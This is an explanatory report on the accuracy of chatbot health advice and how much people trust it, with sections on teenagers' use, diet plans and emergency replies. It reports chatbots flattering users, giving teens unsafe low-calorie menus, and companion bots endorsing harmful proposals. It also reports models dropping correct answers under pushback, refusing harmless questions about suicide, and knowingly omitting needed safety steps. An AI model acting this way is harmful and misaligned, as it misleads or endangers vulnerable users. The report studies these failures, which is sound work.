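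Training models to be warm made them less accurate, even though the training replies were meant to keep the original facts. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest rewarding warmth and accuracy together. In the invented example about a medicine, the agreeable reply scored 0.24 points higher than the correct one, so an accuracy bonus of more than 0.24 points would put the correct reply ahead. Developers could award that bonus automatically on exam questions, which have an answer key.

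Questions about a falling-out with a friend, or about whether to see a doctor over a worry, often have no single correct answer. For these, the researchers suggest training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as the replies of skilled therapists. They consider it an open question whether either approach would preserve both qualities.

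## Does trust in chatbot health advice match its accuracy?

Trust in chatbot health advice only loosely matches its accuracy, at least among adults tested so far. AI systems can now diagnose written cases better than general doctors working alone, but they are less reliable at giving complete advice on what to do next. In a British trial from 2024, people who consulted a chatbot about a medical scenario did no better than people who looked things up as they normally would. In another experiment, lay readers accepted less accurate medical answers almost as often as accurate ones.

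### How often are the answers wrong?

The best-known estimate, from an audit in *BMJ Open*, is that about half of chatbots' health answers are problematic. Nicholas Tiller and colleagues put 50 questions to each of five chatbots in February 2025. Experts rated 30% of the 250 answers somewhat problematic and 19.6% highly problematic, according to CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time*. BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic* defines a problematic answer as one that could plausibly lead a lay reader to ineffective treatment or harm if followed without professional guidance.

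This early result probably overstates the risk for ordinary questions. PsyPost's *AI chatbots fail medical misinformation test returning inaccurate and fabricated advice* lists four chatbots that were less than a year old at the time (Gemini 2.0, DeepSeek V3, Llama 3.3 and Grok 2) and a much older one, ChatGPT 3.5, from November 2022. The researchers also wrote the questions to push the chatbots towards misinformation, which they acknowledge may have inflated the number of bad answers.

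The chatbots did best on vaccines and cancer and worst on nutrition and athletic performance. One likely reason is that health agencies publish a lot of consistent text about vaccines, while advice on diet and training comes from many sources that disagree. The chatbots also did worse on open-ended questions, which accounted for 40 of the roughly 49 highly problematic answers. These questions usually asked for a list, and a chatbot that has to name five treatments has five chances to include a bad one, while closed questions often had a single correct answer.

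The chatbots rarely showed any doubt. They refused only two of the 250 questions and added few caveats to the rest.

Chatbots have done much better on routine questions. In *Patient Education in Bariatric Surgery*, older models answered patients' questions about weight-loss surgery. Graders marked 5.36% of the models' answers as incorrect, compared with 17.34% of human experts' answers. ChatGPT 3.5, which was also in the *BMJ Open* audit, had no incorrect answers. But "incorrect" included answers that left out key information, so the scoring may have penalised experts for being brief.

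*Artificial intelligence chatbots provide inadequately transparent and readable patient information* reports an audit of newer chatbots' answers to questions about a wrist injury. Eight of the 44 answers (18.2%) contained an inaccurate or misleading statement, four from Copilot and four from Gemini 3.5 Flash. ChatGPT 5.5 and Perplexity had none. The graders found no potentially harmful advice, but with only 44 answers, an audit could find none even if the true rate were as high as about 7% (roughly 3 divided by 44).

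In an evaluation cited by *No-Harm-Jury* (2026), physicians judged 5% to 13% of chatbots' replies to real patients' questions unsafe. Audits that use young people's own questions are a better guide to how chatbots answer teenagers than any of these evaluations.

### Advice that leaves something out

An answer can contain no false statements and still be unsafe because it omits something important. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, designed a test that counts omissions as well as bad recommendations. They based its 100 cases on electronic consultations at Stanford, in which a primary care doctor had written to a specialist about a patient. For each case, they listed the actions a doctor might plausibly take, such as ordering a blood test or starting a drug. There were 4,249 actions in total, and three physicians independently rated each one from 1 to 9:

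- 7 to 9 means the doctor should take the action, so leaving it out is an error of omission.
- 4 to 6 means the action is debatable, so neither choice counts as a harmful error.
- 1 to 3 means the doctor should not take the action, so recommending it is an error of commission.

A rating of 1 or 9 means the error could cause severe harm. The researchers counted an error as severe only if all three physicians agreed.

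In the latest version of the study, Wu and colleagues focused on 20 language models and four clinical tools that search medical sources before answering, using tests from May and June 2026. The systems made potentially severe errors in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, and the clinical tools had the lowest error rates. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions.

For comparison, the researchers also scored doing nothing, which could have led to severe harm in 37% of cases. By this measure, the worst system was about a third less risky than doing nothing, and the best was about 92% less risky. Someone who can't see a doctor might therefore be better off with an imperfect chatbot than with no advice.

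Three standard measures show how a correct answer can be incomplete:

precision = appropriate actions recommended / all actions recommended

recall = appropriate actions recommended / all appropriate actions

F1 score = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a patient needs ten things and a chatbot recommends six of them and nothing else. Its precision is 100%, its recall is 60% and its F1 score is 75%. Wu and colleagues also gave more weight to errors that could do more harm. Nearly all the models had lower recall than precision.

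The test may exaggerate the omissions. A language model graded the answers, and it often marked an action as missing when the answer had only implied it. Many of the omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a model may leave implicit. The test also used puzzling cases that doctors had chosen to refer, so we can't use these percentages to estimate how often a member of the public would get dangerous advice.

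All the models did worse when the researchers changed case details that should not have affected the advice. This could be a problem for patients, who often don't know which details matter.

### Diagnosing difficult cases

AI systems have done better at diagnosis. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026) announced results for MAI-DxO, a system that turns a language model into a virtual panel of doctors. The journal *Science* published the results at the same time. Microsoft AI's *The Path to Medical Superintelligence*, about an earlier version, explains that the panel can ask a question, order a test or give a diagnosis, and that it checks the cost and its own reasoning before going on.

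On 304 very difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, MAI-DxO found the right diagnosis 83% of the time. General doctors did so 22% of the time without reference materials and 36% with them. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the doctors 47%. The system did best with OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, and much of the improvement came from these stronger models rather than from the panel.

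The comparison was somewhat unfair to the doctors, who were generalists working alone on cases that hospitals usually give to specialists or teams. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) also points out that the simulation did not show what would happen to patients. Microsoft plans to study the system at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston.

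Researchers there and at Harvard had already tested OpenAI's reasoning model o1 on the records of real emergency patients, as Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) reports. It matched the doctors and often outperformed them. When patients had just arrived and the least information was available, o1 gave an exact or very close diagnosis in 67.1% of 76 cases, compared with 55.3% for doctors.

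### Why the scores disagree

| Test | Systems | What counted as a failure | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| *BMJ Open* audit | Five chatbots, February 2025 | An answer that could mislead a lay reader | 49.6% of answers |
| Wrist injury audit | Four newer chatbots, including ChatGPT 5.5 | Any inaccurate or misleading statement | 18.2% of answers |
| Wu and colleagues | 24 systems, May and June 2026 | A potentially severe error in the advice | 2.9% to 24.6% of cases |
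| Microsoft AI | MAI-DxO, with models up to GPT-5.5 | A wrong diagnosis in a very difficult case | 17% of cases |

The models differ, but so do the tasks. An exam question supplies the relevant facts and asks for one answer. Advice on what to do has many parts, and the chances of missing one add up. Suppose a model includes each essential action 95% of the time, and a case has five of them. If the omissions are independent, the chance of missing at least one is

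1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 23%.

The same model could score 95% on an exam about those actions and still give unsafe advice in nearly a quarter of cases.

Harm ratings also depend on the judge. *No-Harm-Jury* cites work in which language models acting as judges were each consistent with themselves but barely agreed with one another on absolute scores (0.042, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Wu and colleagues largely avoided this problem by checking their grader against three physicians. The grader agreed with the physicians about as well as they agreed with one another (0.80 versus 0.78).

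In most of these tests, a doctor or researcher wrote the case and included the information the model needs. A patient may leave out an important symptom or state a false belief that the model then accepts.

### When ordinary people use a chatbot

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested how well chatbots help people with no medical training. Their Oxford-led trial, published in *Nature Medicine*, recruited 1,298 UK adults between August and October 2024. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about conditions ranging from a cold to bleeding around the brain. Participants imagined having the symptoms, then chose one of five responses, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance. They also named the medical conditions that led them to that choice.

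The researchers randomly assigned people to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group. The control group could use whatever they normally would at home, usually a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's.

When given the full scenario directly, the models named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right response 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right response in fewer than 44.2%. They did no better than the control group at choosing a response, and worse at naming conditions. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high, so if a third of the chatbot users named one, about 47% of the control group did.

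| Stage | Relevant condition named |
|---|---|
| Model given the full scenario | 94.9% |
| Model talking to a participant | About 69% (average of the three models) |
| Participant's final answer | Less than 34.5% |

Part of the loss happened because participants didn't give the models enough information. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out necessary details, and only seven of those participants mentioned more symptoms later. The models also responded inconsistently. Two people described a brain bleed in very similar words, and a chatbot told one of them to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

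Accuracy fell more after the chatbot had mentioned a relevant condition than before. On average, the models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions in their final answers, of which 38.7% were correct. They therefore did only slightly better than someone picking at random from the chatbot's suggestions. One participant explained a choice by saying "the AI seemed pretty confident".

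The usual ways of testing a model would not have predicted these results. The researchers gave the models 236 medical exam questions about the same conditions. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while the people using it scored below 20%. When another language model played the patient, it named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, but its scores were unrelated to those of real people.

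These models are now old, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing symptoms. Bean and colleagues were unsure whether higher exam scores would lead to better results for users. The participants were also acting out a scenario, whereas someone who is really ill knows how the pain feels and has more reason to be careful, but may be frightened.

Wu and colleagues' study gives some evidence from a newer model, although the users were doctors. They had 101 US physicians write plans for patients, sometimes with help from GPT-5.4. Access to AI improved the plans, unlike in the Oxford trial, perhaps because doctors know what to ask and can judge the reply. But the plans doctors wrote with AI scored lower than those leading models wrote alone. The doctors often left out good recommendations that GPT-5.4 had made, and including all of them would have produced better plans than either the doctors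 or the AI wrote.

Both studies therefore found a good deal of under-reliance, which a campaign that simply told people to trust chatbots less could make worse.

### Can readers tell accurate answers from inaccurate ones?

Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, tested whether lay readers' trust depends on the quality of an answer. They took 150 questions that people had asked doctors on the website HealthTap and had GPT-3, an early language model, answer them too. Four physicians judged whether each AI answer was accurate, giving 3 points for "yes", 2 for "maybe" and 1 for "no". The 56% of answers that scored at least 10 of the 12 possible points counted as high accuracy, and the rest as low accuracy.

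The researchers selected 30 answers of each kind, along with 30 from doctors, and showed each participant ten at random. In the first experiment, 98 people guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer. They guessed correctly about half the time for all three kinds, no better than chance, and were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

In the second experiment, 96 people rated the answers without knowing where they came from. They marked each answer as valid or not valid and rated it from 1 to 5 on the other questions.

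| Rating | Doctors' answers | High-accuracy AI | Low-accuracy AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
| Trustworthy | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
| Complete and satisfactory | 3.55 | 4.03 | 3.77 |
| Would follow the advice | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |
| Would seek medical attention | 3.42 | 3.56 | 3.66 |

Readers rated the high-accuracy AI answers above the low-accuracy ones on nearly every measure, so their trust did follow quality a little. The gap was small, however. If a reader had to pick the more accurate of two AI answers using only these judgements of validity, and guessed when they were the same, the chance of success would be

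0.5 + (0.95 − 0.87) / 2 = 0.54.

This is about the same as Steyvers and colleagues found when people judged exam answers with long explanations. People's willingness to follow the advice also did not differ reliably among the three kinds.

The paper's title overstates the problem. An answer with one "yes" and three "maybes" scored 9 points and so counted as low accuracy, although no physician had called it wrong. The physicians also knew they were grading AI answers. When others graded AI and doctors' answers without knowing the source, they found no significant difference in accuracy, but those who knew the source gave the AI answers lower marks. Some "low accuracy" answers were therefore probably quite good, and readers who accepted them weren't always making a mistake.

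Readers also found the doctors' answers harder to follow, rating their understanding at 3.97 out of 5, compared with 4.58 for the high-accuracy AI answers and 4.48 for the low-accuracy ones. At least one published example of a doctor's answer is full of typing errors. The AI may have gained trust through clear writing, as research on processing fluency would predict.

Liao and Sundar gave all their participants false advice, so they could not compare trust in better and worse answers. Shekar and colleagues could, but their participants were mostly aged 18 to 49, imagined themselves as the patient and could not ask a follow-up question.

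GPT-3's high error rate matters less for the main conclusion, because the experiment tested how readers judged answers. Suppose readers accept 95% of accurate answers and 87% of inaccurate ones, however accurate the model is. If 56 of 100 answers are accurate, they accept about 38 inaccurate ones (44 × 0.87). If 95 are accurate, they accept only about 4. A better model would prevent most of the false beliefs, but readers would still catch only 13% of its errors. They might catch even fewer in practice, since people have little reason to check a chatbot that is nearly always right.

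### A nurse's advice and common sense

People say they trust a nurse more than a chatbot when they know which one is advising them. *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice* (Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg, 2026) surveyed 1,502 US adults aged 18 to 99 in July 2025. All participants read conversations in which a fictional person asked for health advice. The researchers told some participants that the adviser was a human nurse, and others that it was a specialised "AI nurse" or ChatGPT.

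On a scale from 1 to 5, participants rated the credibility of the advice at 3.53 when it came from the human nurse, 3.21 from ChatGPT and 3.13 from the AI nurse. The difference between the two AI sources could be due to chance, so there was no clear evidence that describing a chatbot as a medical specialist made it more credible. Companies may therefore be unable to win more trust just by giving a chatbot a medical title, although a real product would also have a logo, a design and perhaps a hospital's name behind it.

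Shekar and colleagues' readers rated AI answers at least as highly as doctors' answers when they did not know the source. This does not necessarily contradict Landrum and colleagues' results, because Shekar and colleagues compared different texts, while Landrum and colleagues changed only the label. People can prefer advice from a professional and still like a chatbot's text better when nobody tells them who wrote it. In a third experiment, Shekar and colleagues found that the label "doctor" made people trust the high-accuracy AI answers more.

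The label probably matters less in daily life than in the survey. Landrum and colleagues excluded everyone who failed to identify the source correctly, so all the remaining participants had noticed the label.

Whether the advice fitted common sense mattered about as much as who gave it. In two scenarios, the researchers compared intuitive advice with accurate advice that most people would find surprising. For someone with chest discomfort, the intuitive advice was to go to the emergency room, while the surprising advice was to treat acid reflux, because the details made a heart attack unlikely. Participants rated the intuitive advice as more credible than the surprising advice (3.46 versus 3.12). The gap was larger for chest pain (0.48 points) than for a question about diet and cholesterol (0.20 points).

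Common sense is an understandable way to judge advice you can't check, and with chest pain it errs on the safe side. But it fails when the truth is surprising or a falsehood sounds sensible. Someone who rejects an absurd cure because it sounds wrong could ignore good advice for the same reason, whether it comes from a chatbot or a nurse.

Distrust of doctors may also lead some people to turn to AI. Participants who were more sceptical of medicine, for example because they thought they understood their health better than most doctors, tended to rate the AI nurse as more competent. The correlation was weak (0.18) and did not appear for ChatGPT.

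### Persuading people to take good advice

A persuasive chatbot could help people who neglect good advice. Researchers tested this in 2025 with 1,297 parents in the US, Canada and the UK, whose average age was 43. Each had a child who was eligible for the vaccine against human papillomavirus (HPV), a common virus that can cause cancer, but who had not had it as far as the parent knew. Some parents talked to GPT-4o about the vaccine for three minutes, some read their government's health material for at least three minutes, and a control group did neither.

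The chatbot's usual persuasive style raised parents' stated intention to vaccinate by 0.48 standard deviations compared with the control group. The government material did about as well, at 0.53. A version of the chatbot with shorter, more conversational replies raised intention by 0.33. This fits evidence that longer, more informative replies persuade better, although the trial did not isolate the effect of the amount of information.

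After 45 days, neither version of the chatbot had a measurable effect on parents' intention to vaccinate their child, while the government material still had a modest one. None of the three increased the number of parents who said their child had received the vaccine. That may be too little time to arrange an appointment, but the chatbot's fading effect on intention suggests that more time would not have changed its result much.

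A chatbot can therefore persuade people to accept accurate advice, at least briefly, but here it had no advantage over a well-written page. The page is also easier to check, because health officials can approve every sentence before anyone reads it. A chatbot may be more persuasive than the page when someone has a worry that the page does not cover.

### How many people rely on chatbots for health?

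In June 2026, the Pew Research Center surveyed 3,488 US adults. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports that 34% had used a chatbot for at least one of eight health reasons. A quarter of all adults had used one to work out what was causing symptoms, and 18% to get information they were uncomfortable talking about.

Another 15% used a chatbot to help decide whether to see a doctor, nearly half of those who used chatbots for health. Participants in the Oxford trial usually got a similar decision wrong, with or without a chatbot. The people in the survey had newer models, so their results may be better, but like the trial participants, they had to describe their symptoms and decide how to act on the reply.

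Among survey respondents who had used chatbots for health, 47% found the information extremely or very helpful, 48% somewhat helpful and 5% unhelpful. These ratings don't measure how accurate the answers were. Most minor illnesses get better by themselves, so someone who follows poor advice about a sore throat will often recover and have no reason to blame the chatbot. Some people may also have stopped using chatbots for health after bad experiences, though the survey still counted anyone who said they had "ever" used one.

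Pew found that 44% of adults aged 18 to 29 used chatbots for health, the highest share of any age group, compared with 17% of those aged 65 and over. It did not survey anyone under 18.

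## What health questions do young people ask chatbots, and how good are the answers?

About one in five Americans aged 12 to 21 has asked a chatbot for mental health advice, and many teenagers also ask about physical health. Most say the advice helps, but tests have found problems with the answers. Popular chatbots wrote weight-loss menus for 15-year-olds that had about 700 kcal a day less than a dietitian's, and models from late 2026 still missed many indirect signs of suicide risk. All these tests used invented teenagers, so they are only a rough guide to the answers real teenagers get.

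### How many ask about mental health?

The most detailed figures come from a survey led by the research organisation RAND. In November 2025, it questioned a nationally representative sample of 1,009 people aged 12 to 21, and 19.2% had used a chatbot for mental health advice (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2026, *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents*). RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026) gives 13.1% for a similar survey a year earlier. It also describes the question as covering advice or help when feeling sad, angry, nervous or stressed, so the 19.2% includes people having an ordinary bad day as well as people with an illness. Almost the same share (19.8%) had received counselling from a professional.

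Of those who had asked a chatbot, 42.8% did so at least monthly, 91.7% found the advice somewhat or very helpful, and 63.3% had told no one. These figures come from about 190 people, so they could be off by several percentage points.

People who had recently talked to a doctor about their mental health had nearly twice the odds of having asked a chatbot too. So young people don't use chatbots only as a substitute for seeing a doctor. Those with more serious problems may be turning to both.

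Other surveys give very different percentages. *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) reports that 12% of US teenagers in a Pew Research Center survey had used a chatbot for emotional support or advice. In the Family Online Safety Institute's *Convenience Drives Teen Generative AI Use* (2025), 42% had talked to one about their feelings.

| Survey | Who answered | Use of a chatbot | Share |
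|---|---|---|---|
| McBain and colleagues | 1,009 Americans aged 12–21, November 2025 | Mental health advice, ever | 19.2% |
| McClain and colleagues | 1,458 Americans aged 13–17, September–October 2025 | Emotional support or advice, ever | 12% |
| Family Online Safety Institute | 1,000 American AI users aged 15–18, published November 2025 | Talked about feelings, ever | 42% |

The 42% is so high partly because the institute surveyed only people who used AI. Pew found that 64% of teenagers use chatbots. If that also held for the institute's age group, 42% of users would be about 27% of everyone in that group (0.42 × 0.64).

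Age also matters. In the RAND survey, the odds of having asked a chatbot were 3.65 times as high for 18- to 21-year-olds as for 12- to 14-year-olds. If 10% of the younger group had asked, for example, about 29% of the older group would have. Pew's survey stopped at 17, so we should expect its figure to be lower than RAND's. Among US adults under 30, one in five say they get emotional support from chatbots, according to Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026).

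The wording of the questions could explain some of the remaining difference. A teenager who asked a chatbot how to calm down before an exam would probably say yes to RAND's question, but might not think of that as "emotional support".

All three surveys are also about a year old, and use is growing quickly. OPB's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (October 2026) reports that most children say they use chatbots for homework and when they feel stressed, lonely or anxious. This is a much broader category than asking for mental health advice.

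### Physical health, food and sex

Fewer surveys ask about physical health. For *How Teens Are Using AI to Learn, Create, and Connect*, Bickham, Schwamm and colleagues (2026) surveyed about 2,850 chatbot users aged 13 to 17 in late 2025. The share who often or almost always asked for personal advice about physical health was 28% in the US, 34% in Brazil and 14% in France. The figures for mental health were nearly the same. The report is inconsistent about whether these are shares of all the teenagers surveyed or only of those who had asked for personal advice, so they are hard to compare with RAND's 19.2%.

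In Bickham and colleagues' survey, US boys were more likely than girls to ask chatbots often about physical health (35% against 21%), but in the RAND survey, girls and young women had about twice the odds of having asked about mental health. The results may differ partly because the boys in Bickham and colleagues' survey used chatbots more for nearly everything. According to the Digital Wellness Lab's questionnaire for that survey, Google sponsored the study and had paid its lead researcher for consulting.

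The share may be higher for health information in general. *SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey by Avripas and colleagues whose title puts it at nearly half of teenagers.

*Artificial intelligence diet plans underestimate nutrient intake compared to dietitians in adolescents* (Bilen, Kalkan and Yılmaz Önal, 2026) cites a survey of 315 Bulgarian students aged 15 to 19. About 31% had looked online for information on healthy eating, and only 10.5% had asked a family doctor. The survey counted ChatGPT together with ordinary websites, so it doesn't show how many students used a chatbot.

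None of these figures separates questions about sex or drugs, which teenagers may be especially reluctant to ask an adult, from other health questions. The closest evidence comes from interviews with US women in *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (2026). Fifteen of them found chatbots useful for questions about sexual and reproductive health, and ten had made health decisions based on the answers, such as booking an appointment. Teenagers may use chatbots in the same way, but we can't tell from these interviews.

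### Why ask a chatbot?

Teenagers who ask chatbots health questions don't seem to do so because they think AI knows more than a doctor. In McClain and colleagues' survey, 38% thought today's AI would be worse than professionals at making a medical diagnosis, and 22% thought it would be better.

Availability is a more likely reason. In *Teens are turning to AI chatbots for emotional support*, Moore, Kelly and Dvir (2026), clinicians who work with adolescents, describe a hypothetical girl who lies awake at 2 a.m. worrying about a friend. She messages a chatbot instead of waking her parents, and 20 minutes later she is calm enough to sleep. They say this pattern is very common.

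Some young people also have few other people to ask. A 13-year-old Brazilian boy told Bickham and colleagues that he asked AI about physical and emotional problems because "I don't have many people to count on". His parents worked a lot and he had no friends. Embarrassment probably matters too, since about three quarters of the US and French teenagers described the chatbot they used as nonjudgmental.

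An imperfect answer may be better than none for someone who would otherwise ask nobody, as Wu and colleagues' comparison with doing nothing suggests. Among teenagers who had acted on a chatbot's advice, about 80% in the US and Brazil and 58% in France said it had made things better, and no more than 4% in any country said it had made them worse. But these figures cover every kind of advice, including advice about careers and hobbies.

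### Does helpful mean accurate?

The 91.7% who found a chatbot's mental health advice helpful were rating their own satisfaction. To judge whether the advice was right, they would need to know what a good therapist would have said, and few people do. Bad moods also tend to pass whatever the advice. RAND's researchers suggest that the high ratings may partly reflect chatbots' tendency to flatter users, which is plausible because adults in experiments preferred agreeable replies.

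A chatbot's mistakes are harder to correct when young people tell no one they used it. Adults in Jones and colleagues' experiments learned which assistant to trust only when someone told them the correct answers. A parent or doctor could do the same for a teenager, but only if they know what the chatbot said. The 63.3% who told no one amount to about 12% of everyone in RAND's age range. Their parents may not suspect they use chatbots, since only about half of parents in the Pew survey thought their teenager did, compared with the 64% of teenagers who said they did.

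Teenagers who don't tell an adult about the chatbot may still talk to one about the problem, though. Most of the teenagers in Bickham and colleagues' survey had also asked a parent about the same topic (72% in the US, 73% in Brazil and 55% in France), and about 40% in the US and Brazil had asked a doctor. They would have heard a second opinion, even if the adult didn't know about the chatbot's answer and so couldn't correct it. Some of them may have asked the chatbot only because it was private.

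### Diet plans for 15-year-olds

Bilen and colleagues tested whether chatbots give teenagers safe weight-loss plans. They invented four 15-year-olds, a boy and a girl who were overweight and a boy and a girl with obesity. They asked the free versions of five chatbots (ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4.1, Bing Chat and Perplexity) for a three-day plan for each teenager. The prompts, in Turkish, gave the teenager's age, sex, height and weight but no calorie target. The researchers compared the resulting 60 daily menus with menus that a specialist dietitian had written for the same teenagers.

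The chatbots' menus averaged 695 kcal a day less than the dietitian's. Science News Explores' *AI may be giving teens bad diet advice* compares this to skipping a whole meal. The researchers' published analysis implies averages of roughly 1,500 kcal for the chatbots and 2,200 for the dietitian. Some chatbot menus were close to the dietitian's, while others were more than 1,000 kcal lower.

Most of the missing energy was carbohydrate. The menus were short of about 115 g of carbohydrate, 20 g of protein and 16 g of fat. Carbohydrate and protein provide about 4 kcal per gram and fat about 9, so

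115 × 4 + 20 × 4 + 16 × 9 = 684 kcal,

which nearly matches the measured gap. Carbohydrate accounts for two thirds of it.

| Share of energy from | Chatbots | Dietitian | Guideline for ages 4–18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbohydrate | 32.4–36.3% | 44–46% | 45–65% |
| Fat | 41.5–44.5% | 36–37% | 25–35% |
| Protein | 21.5–23.7% | 18–20% | 10–30% |

The chatbots' menus had fewer grams of protein and fat than the dietitian's, so the statement in Science News Explores that chatbots tended to recommend too much of both is true only of the percentages. The protein percentage was also within the guideline that the researchers used for the dietitian's menus, although they call it too high by a stricter one.

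Part of the gap arises because the dietitian cut 500 kcal a day only for the two teenagers with obesity. The dietitian made no cut for the two who were overweight, because the aim at that age is usually to hold weight steady during growth. The chatbots were asked for help with weight loss and tried to provide it, but a good adviser would have questioned whether the two overweight teenagers should be losing weight at all. Stephanie Partridge, a public health researcher at the University of Sydney, told Science News Explores that teenagers shouldn't restrict calories without supervision from a health professional.

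This kind of mistake would be hard for a teenager to notice. Someone eating 1,500 kcal a day would probably lose weight, which is what they asked for, and might well call the plan very helpful. Harm to their growth, bone development or relationship with food could take much longer to appear.

Another Sydney researcher, Rebecca Raeside, objects that no teenager wrote the prompts. Teenagers might leave out their weight, ask for something much more extreme, or ask follow-up questions. She adds that the young people she works with often combine a chatbot's advice with other information, so they may not follow a bad plan exactly. However, a US dietitian who treats eating disorders told the magazine that some patients side with the chatbot when it supports their unhealthy beliefs about weight.

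The low-carbohydrate pattern may also depend on the request. *An Analysis of the Nutritional Value of Diets*, which was not about teenagers, tested menus from ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot at set energy levels. Carbohydrate supplied 54% to 59% of the energy in these menus. Bilen and colleagues suggest that a request to lose weight may lead chatbots towards the low-carbohydrate diets that are popular online.

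Earlier models had similar problems. *How do Artificial Intelligence chatbots respond to questions from adolescent personas* (Sheen, Mullarkey and colleagues, 2025) tested ChatGPT 3.5 and Claude Instant around the start of 2024 with questions from invented children aged 10 and 15. The chatbots discouraged crash diets and suggested talking to a trusted adult, but they didn't ask for more details. They also gave tips for eating less, such as drinking water to avoid snacking.

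### Replies in an emergency

In *Characteristics and Safety of Consumer Chatbots for Emergent Adolescent Health Concerns*, Brewster, Zahedivash and colleagues (2025) tested 25 chatbots in the first half of 2025. A researcher played a teenager dealing with suicidal thoughts, sexual assault or substance use. Two paediatricians then graded the conversations without knowing which chatbot had produced them.

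General assistants, the type that includes ChatGPT, gave an appropriate reply 83.3% of the time. Companion chatbots, designed to act as a friend or partner, gave one only 22.2% of the time. General assistants directed the teenager to a specific source of help in 73.3% of conversations, compared with 11.1% for companions. There were only 75 conversations, but a gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

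Companions also did badly in Clark (2025), *The Ability of AI Therapy Bots to Set Limits With Distressed Adolescents*, which presented ten therapy and companion bots with six harmful proposals from troubled teenagers. The bots endorsed the proposals almost a third of the time. All ten responded to explicit talk of suicide or violence, but three supported a depressed girl's plan to join her AI friends "in eternity", apparently without recognising what it meant.

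*AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*, a review by Zuromski, Meagher and colleagues (2026), found that newer models respond better to direct statements about suicide. They still struggle when a teenager only hints at the danger or reveals it gradually over several messages. Chatbots also sometimes make the opposite mistake, refusing even harmless questions about suicide. The review found no study of real conversations between young people and chatbots on this subject, and none that followed young users to see whether chatbots made them safer or less safe.

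Chatbot companies face lawsuits over harm to minors, and the review describes two boys, aged 14 and 16, who died by suicide after discussing it with chatbots. In such cases, the chatbot's role in the death remains an allegation, and individual cases can't show how common such harm is.

### The models of late 2026

In November 2026, Mock and colleagues published the largest test of newer models. Clinicians wrote 106 scenarios about teenagers aged 13 to 17, covering emergencies, medical advice and reliance on AI. Another language model played the teenager, sometimes accepting help and sometimes refusing it or pressing the chatbot for a different answer. This produced 32,555 conversations with 18 chatbots. The researchers tested each chatbot with and without an added instruction that said the user was a teenager and described how to keep them safe.

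The chatbots failed 43.3% of the safety checks without the instruction and 24.9% with it. The choice of chatbot made a bigger difference. Without the instruction, failure rates ranged from 14.0% for GPT-6.1 Sol to 62.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

| Type of failure | Without the instruction | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Encouraging or not addressing emotional dependence | 54% | 15% |
| Helping with substance misuse | 56% | 22% |
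| Not responding properly to indirect signs of suicide risk | 52% | 52% |

These figures overstate how often a single conversation goes wrong. Each scenario had several versions, and a chatbot failed a check if it failed in any of them. A chatbot that failed 10% of the time in each of five independent versions would fail the check about 41% of the time (1 − 0.9⁵). In the conversations that compared teenagers who accepted help with those who declined it, the failure rate was about 20% to 24% without the instruction and 13% with it.

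An accurate answer can also fail a check. Even with the instruction, the chatbots failed the check on diagnosing mental health conditions 60% of the time and the check on diagnosing medical conditions 66% of the time. A chatbot can fail these checks by telling a teenager that they have a particular condition, even if it is right. The researchers sensibly treat diagnosis as a job for a clinician, but the test doesn't measure how accurate the diagnoses were.

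Without the instruction, failures on diagnosing mental health conditions and on substance misuse each rose by about 12 points when the teenager pushed back against a refusal or safety limit. Chatbots similarly drop correct answers when adults insist on false ones.

A language model also graded the conversations, and its ratings of the relevant replies' quality agreed only moderately with clinicians' ratings (0.66, where 1 is perfect agreement). The researchers tested the models through software developers' interfaces rather than the apps teenagers use, which may have extra safeguards.

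Some models write out their reasoning before replying, which gives a clue to why some replies fail. When the reasoning didn't identify a risk, 66% of replies failed. When it identified the risk but didn't plan everything the situation called for, 58% failed, compared with 14% when it did both. In 6% of cases, a model identified the danger in its reasoning but deliberately left out or postponed a necessary step, almost always because the teenager had refused help.

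## Are young users easier to mislead than adults?

We don't know whether chatbots mislead young people more easily than adults. The large persuasion experiments included only adults, and no published experiment seems to have tested how often minors believe wrong health answers from a chatbot. Studies of websites suggest that younger teenagers are worse than older ones at rejecting false information. But a persuasion experiment that compared adults of different ages found no clear difference, and in another study the youngest adults trusted a chatbot-like system less than older ones did. Even if young people are no easier to mislead, they could end up with more false beliefs if they ask more questions or discuss the answers with fewer people.

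### The missing experiment

To test how easily chatbots mislead minors, researchers would have to give some of the minors false information. With health advice, they would also need parents' consent and a reliable way to correct the false beliefs afterwards. These requirements probably explain much of the gap in research on minors.

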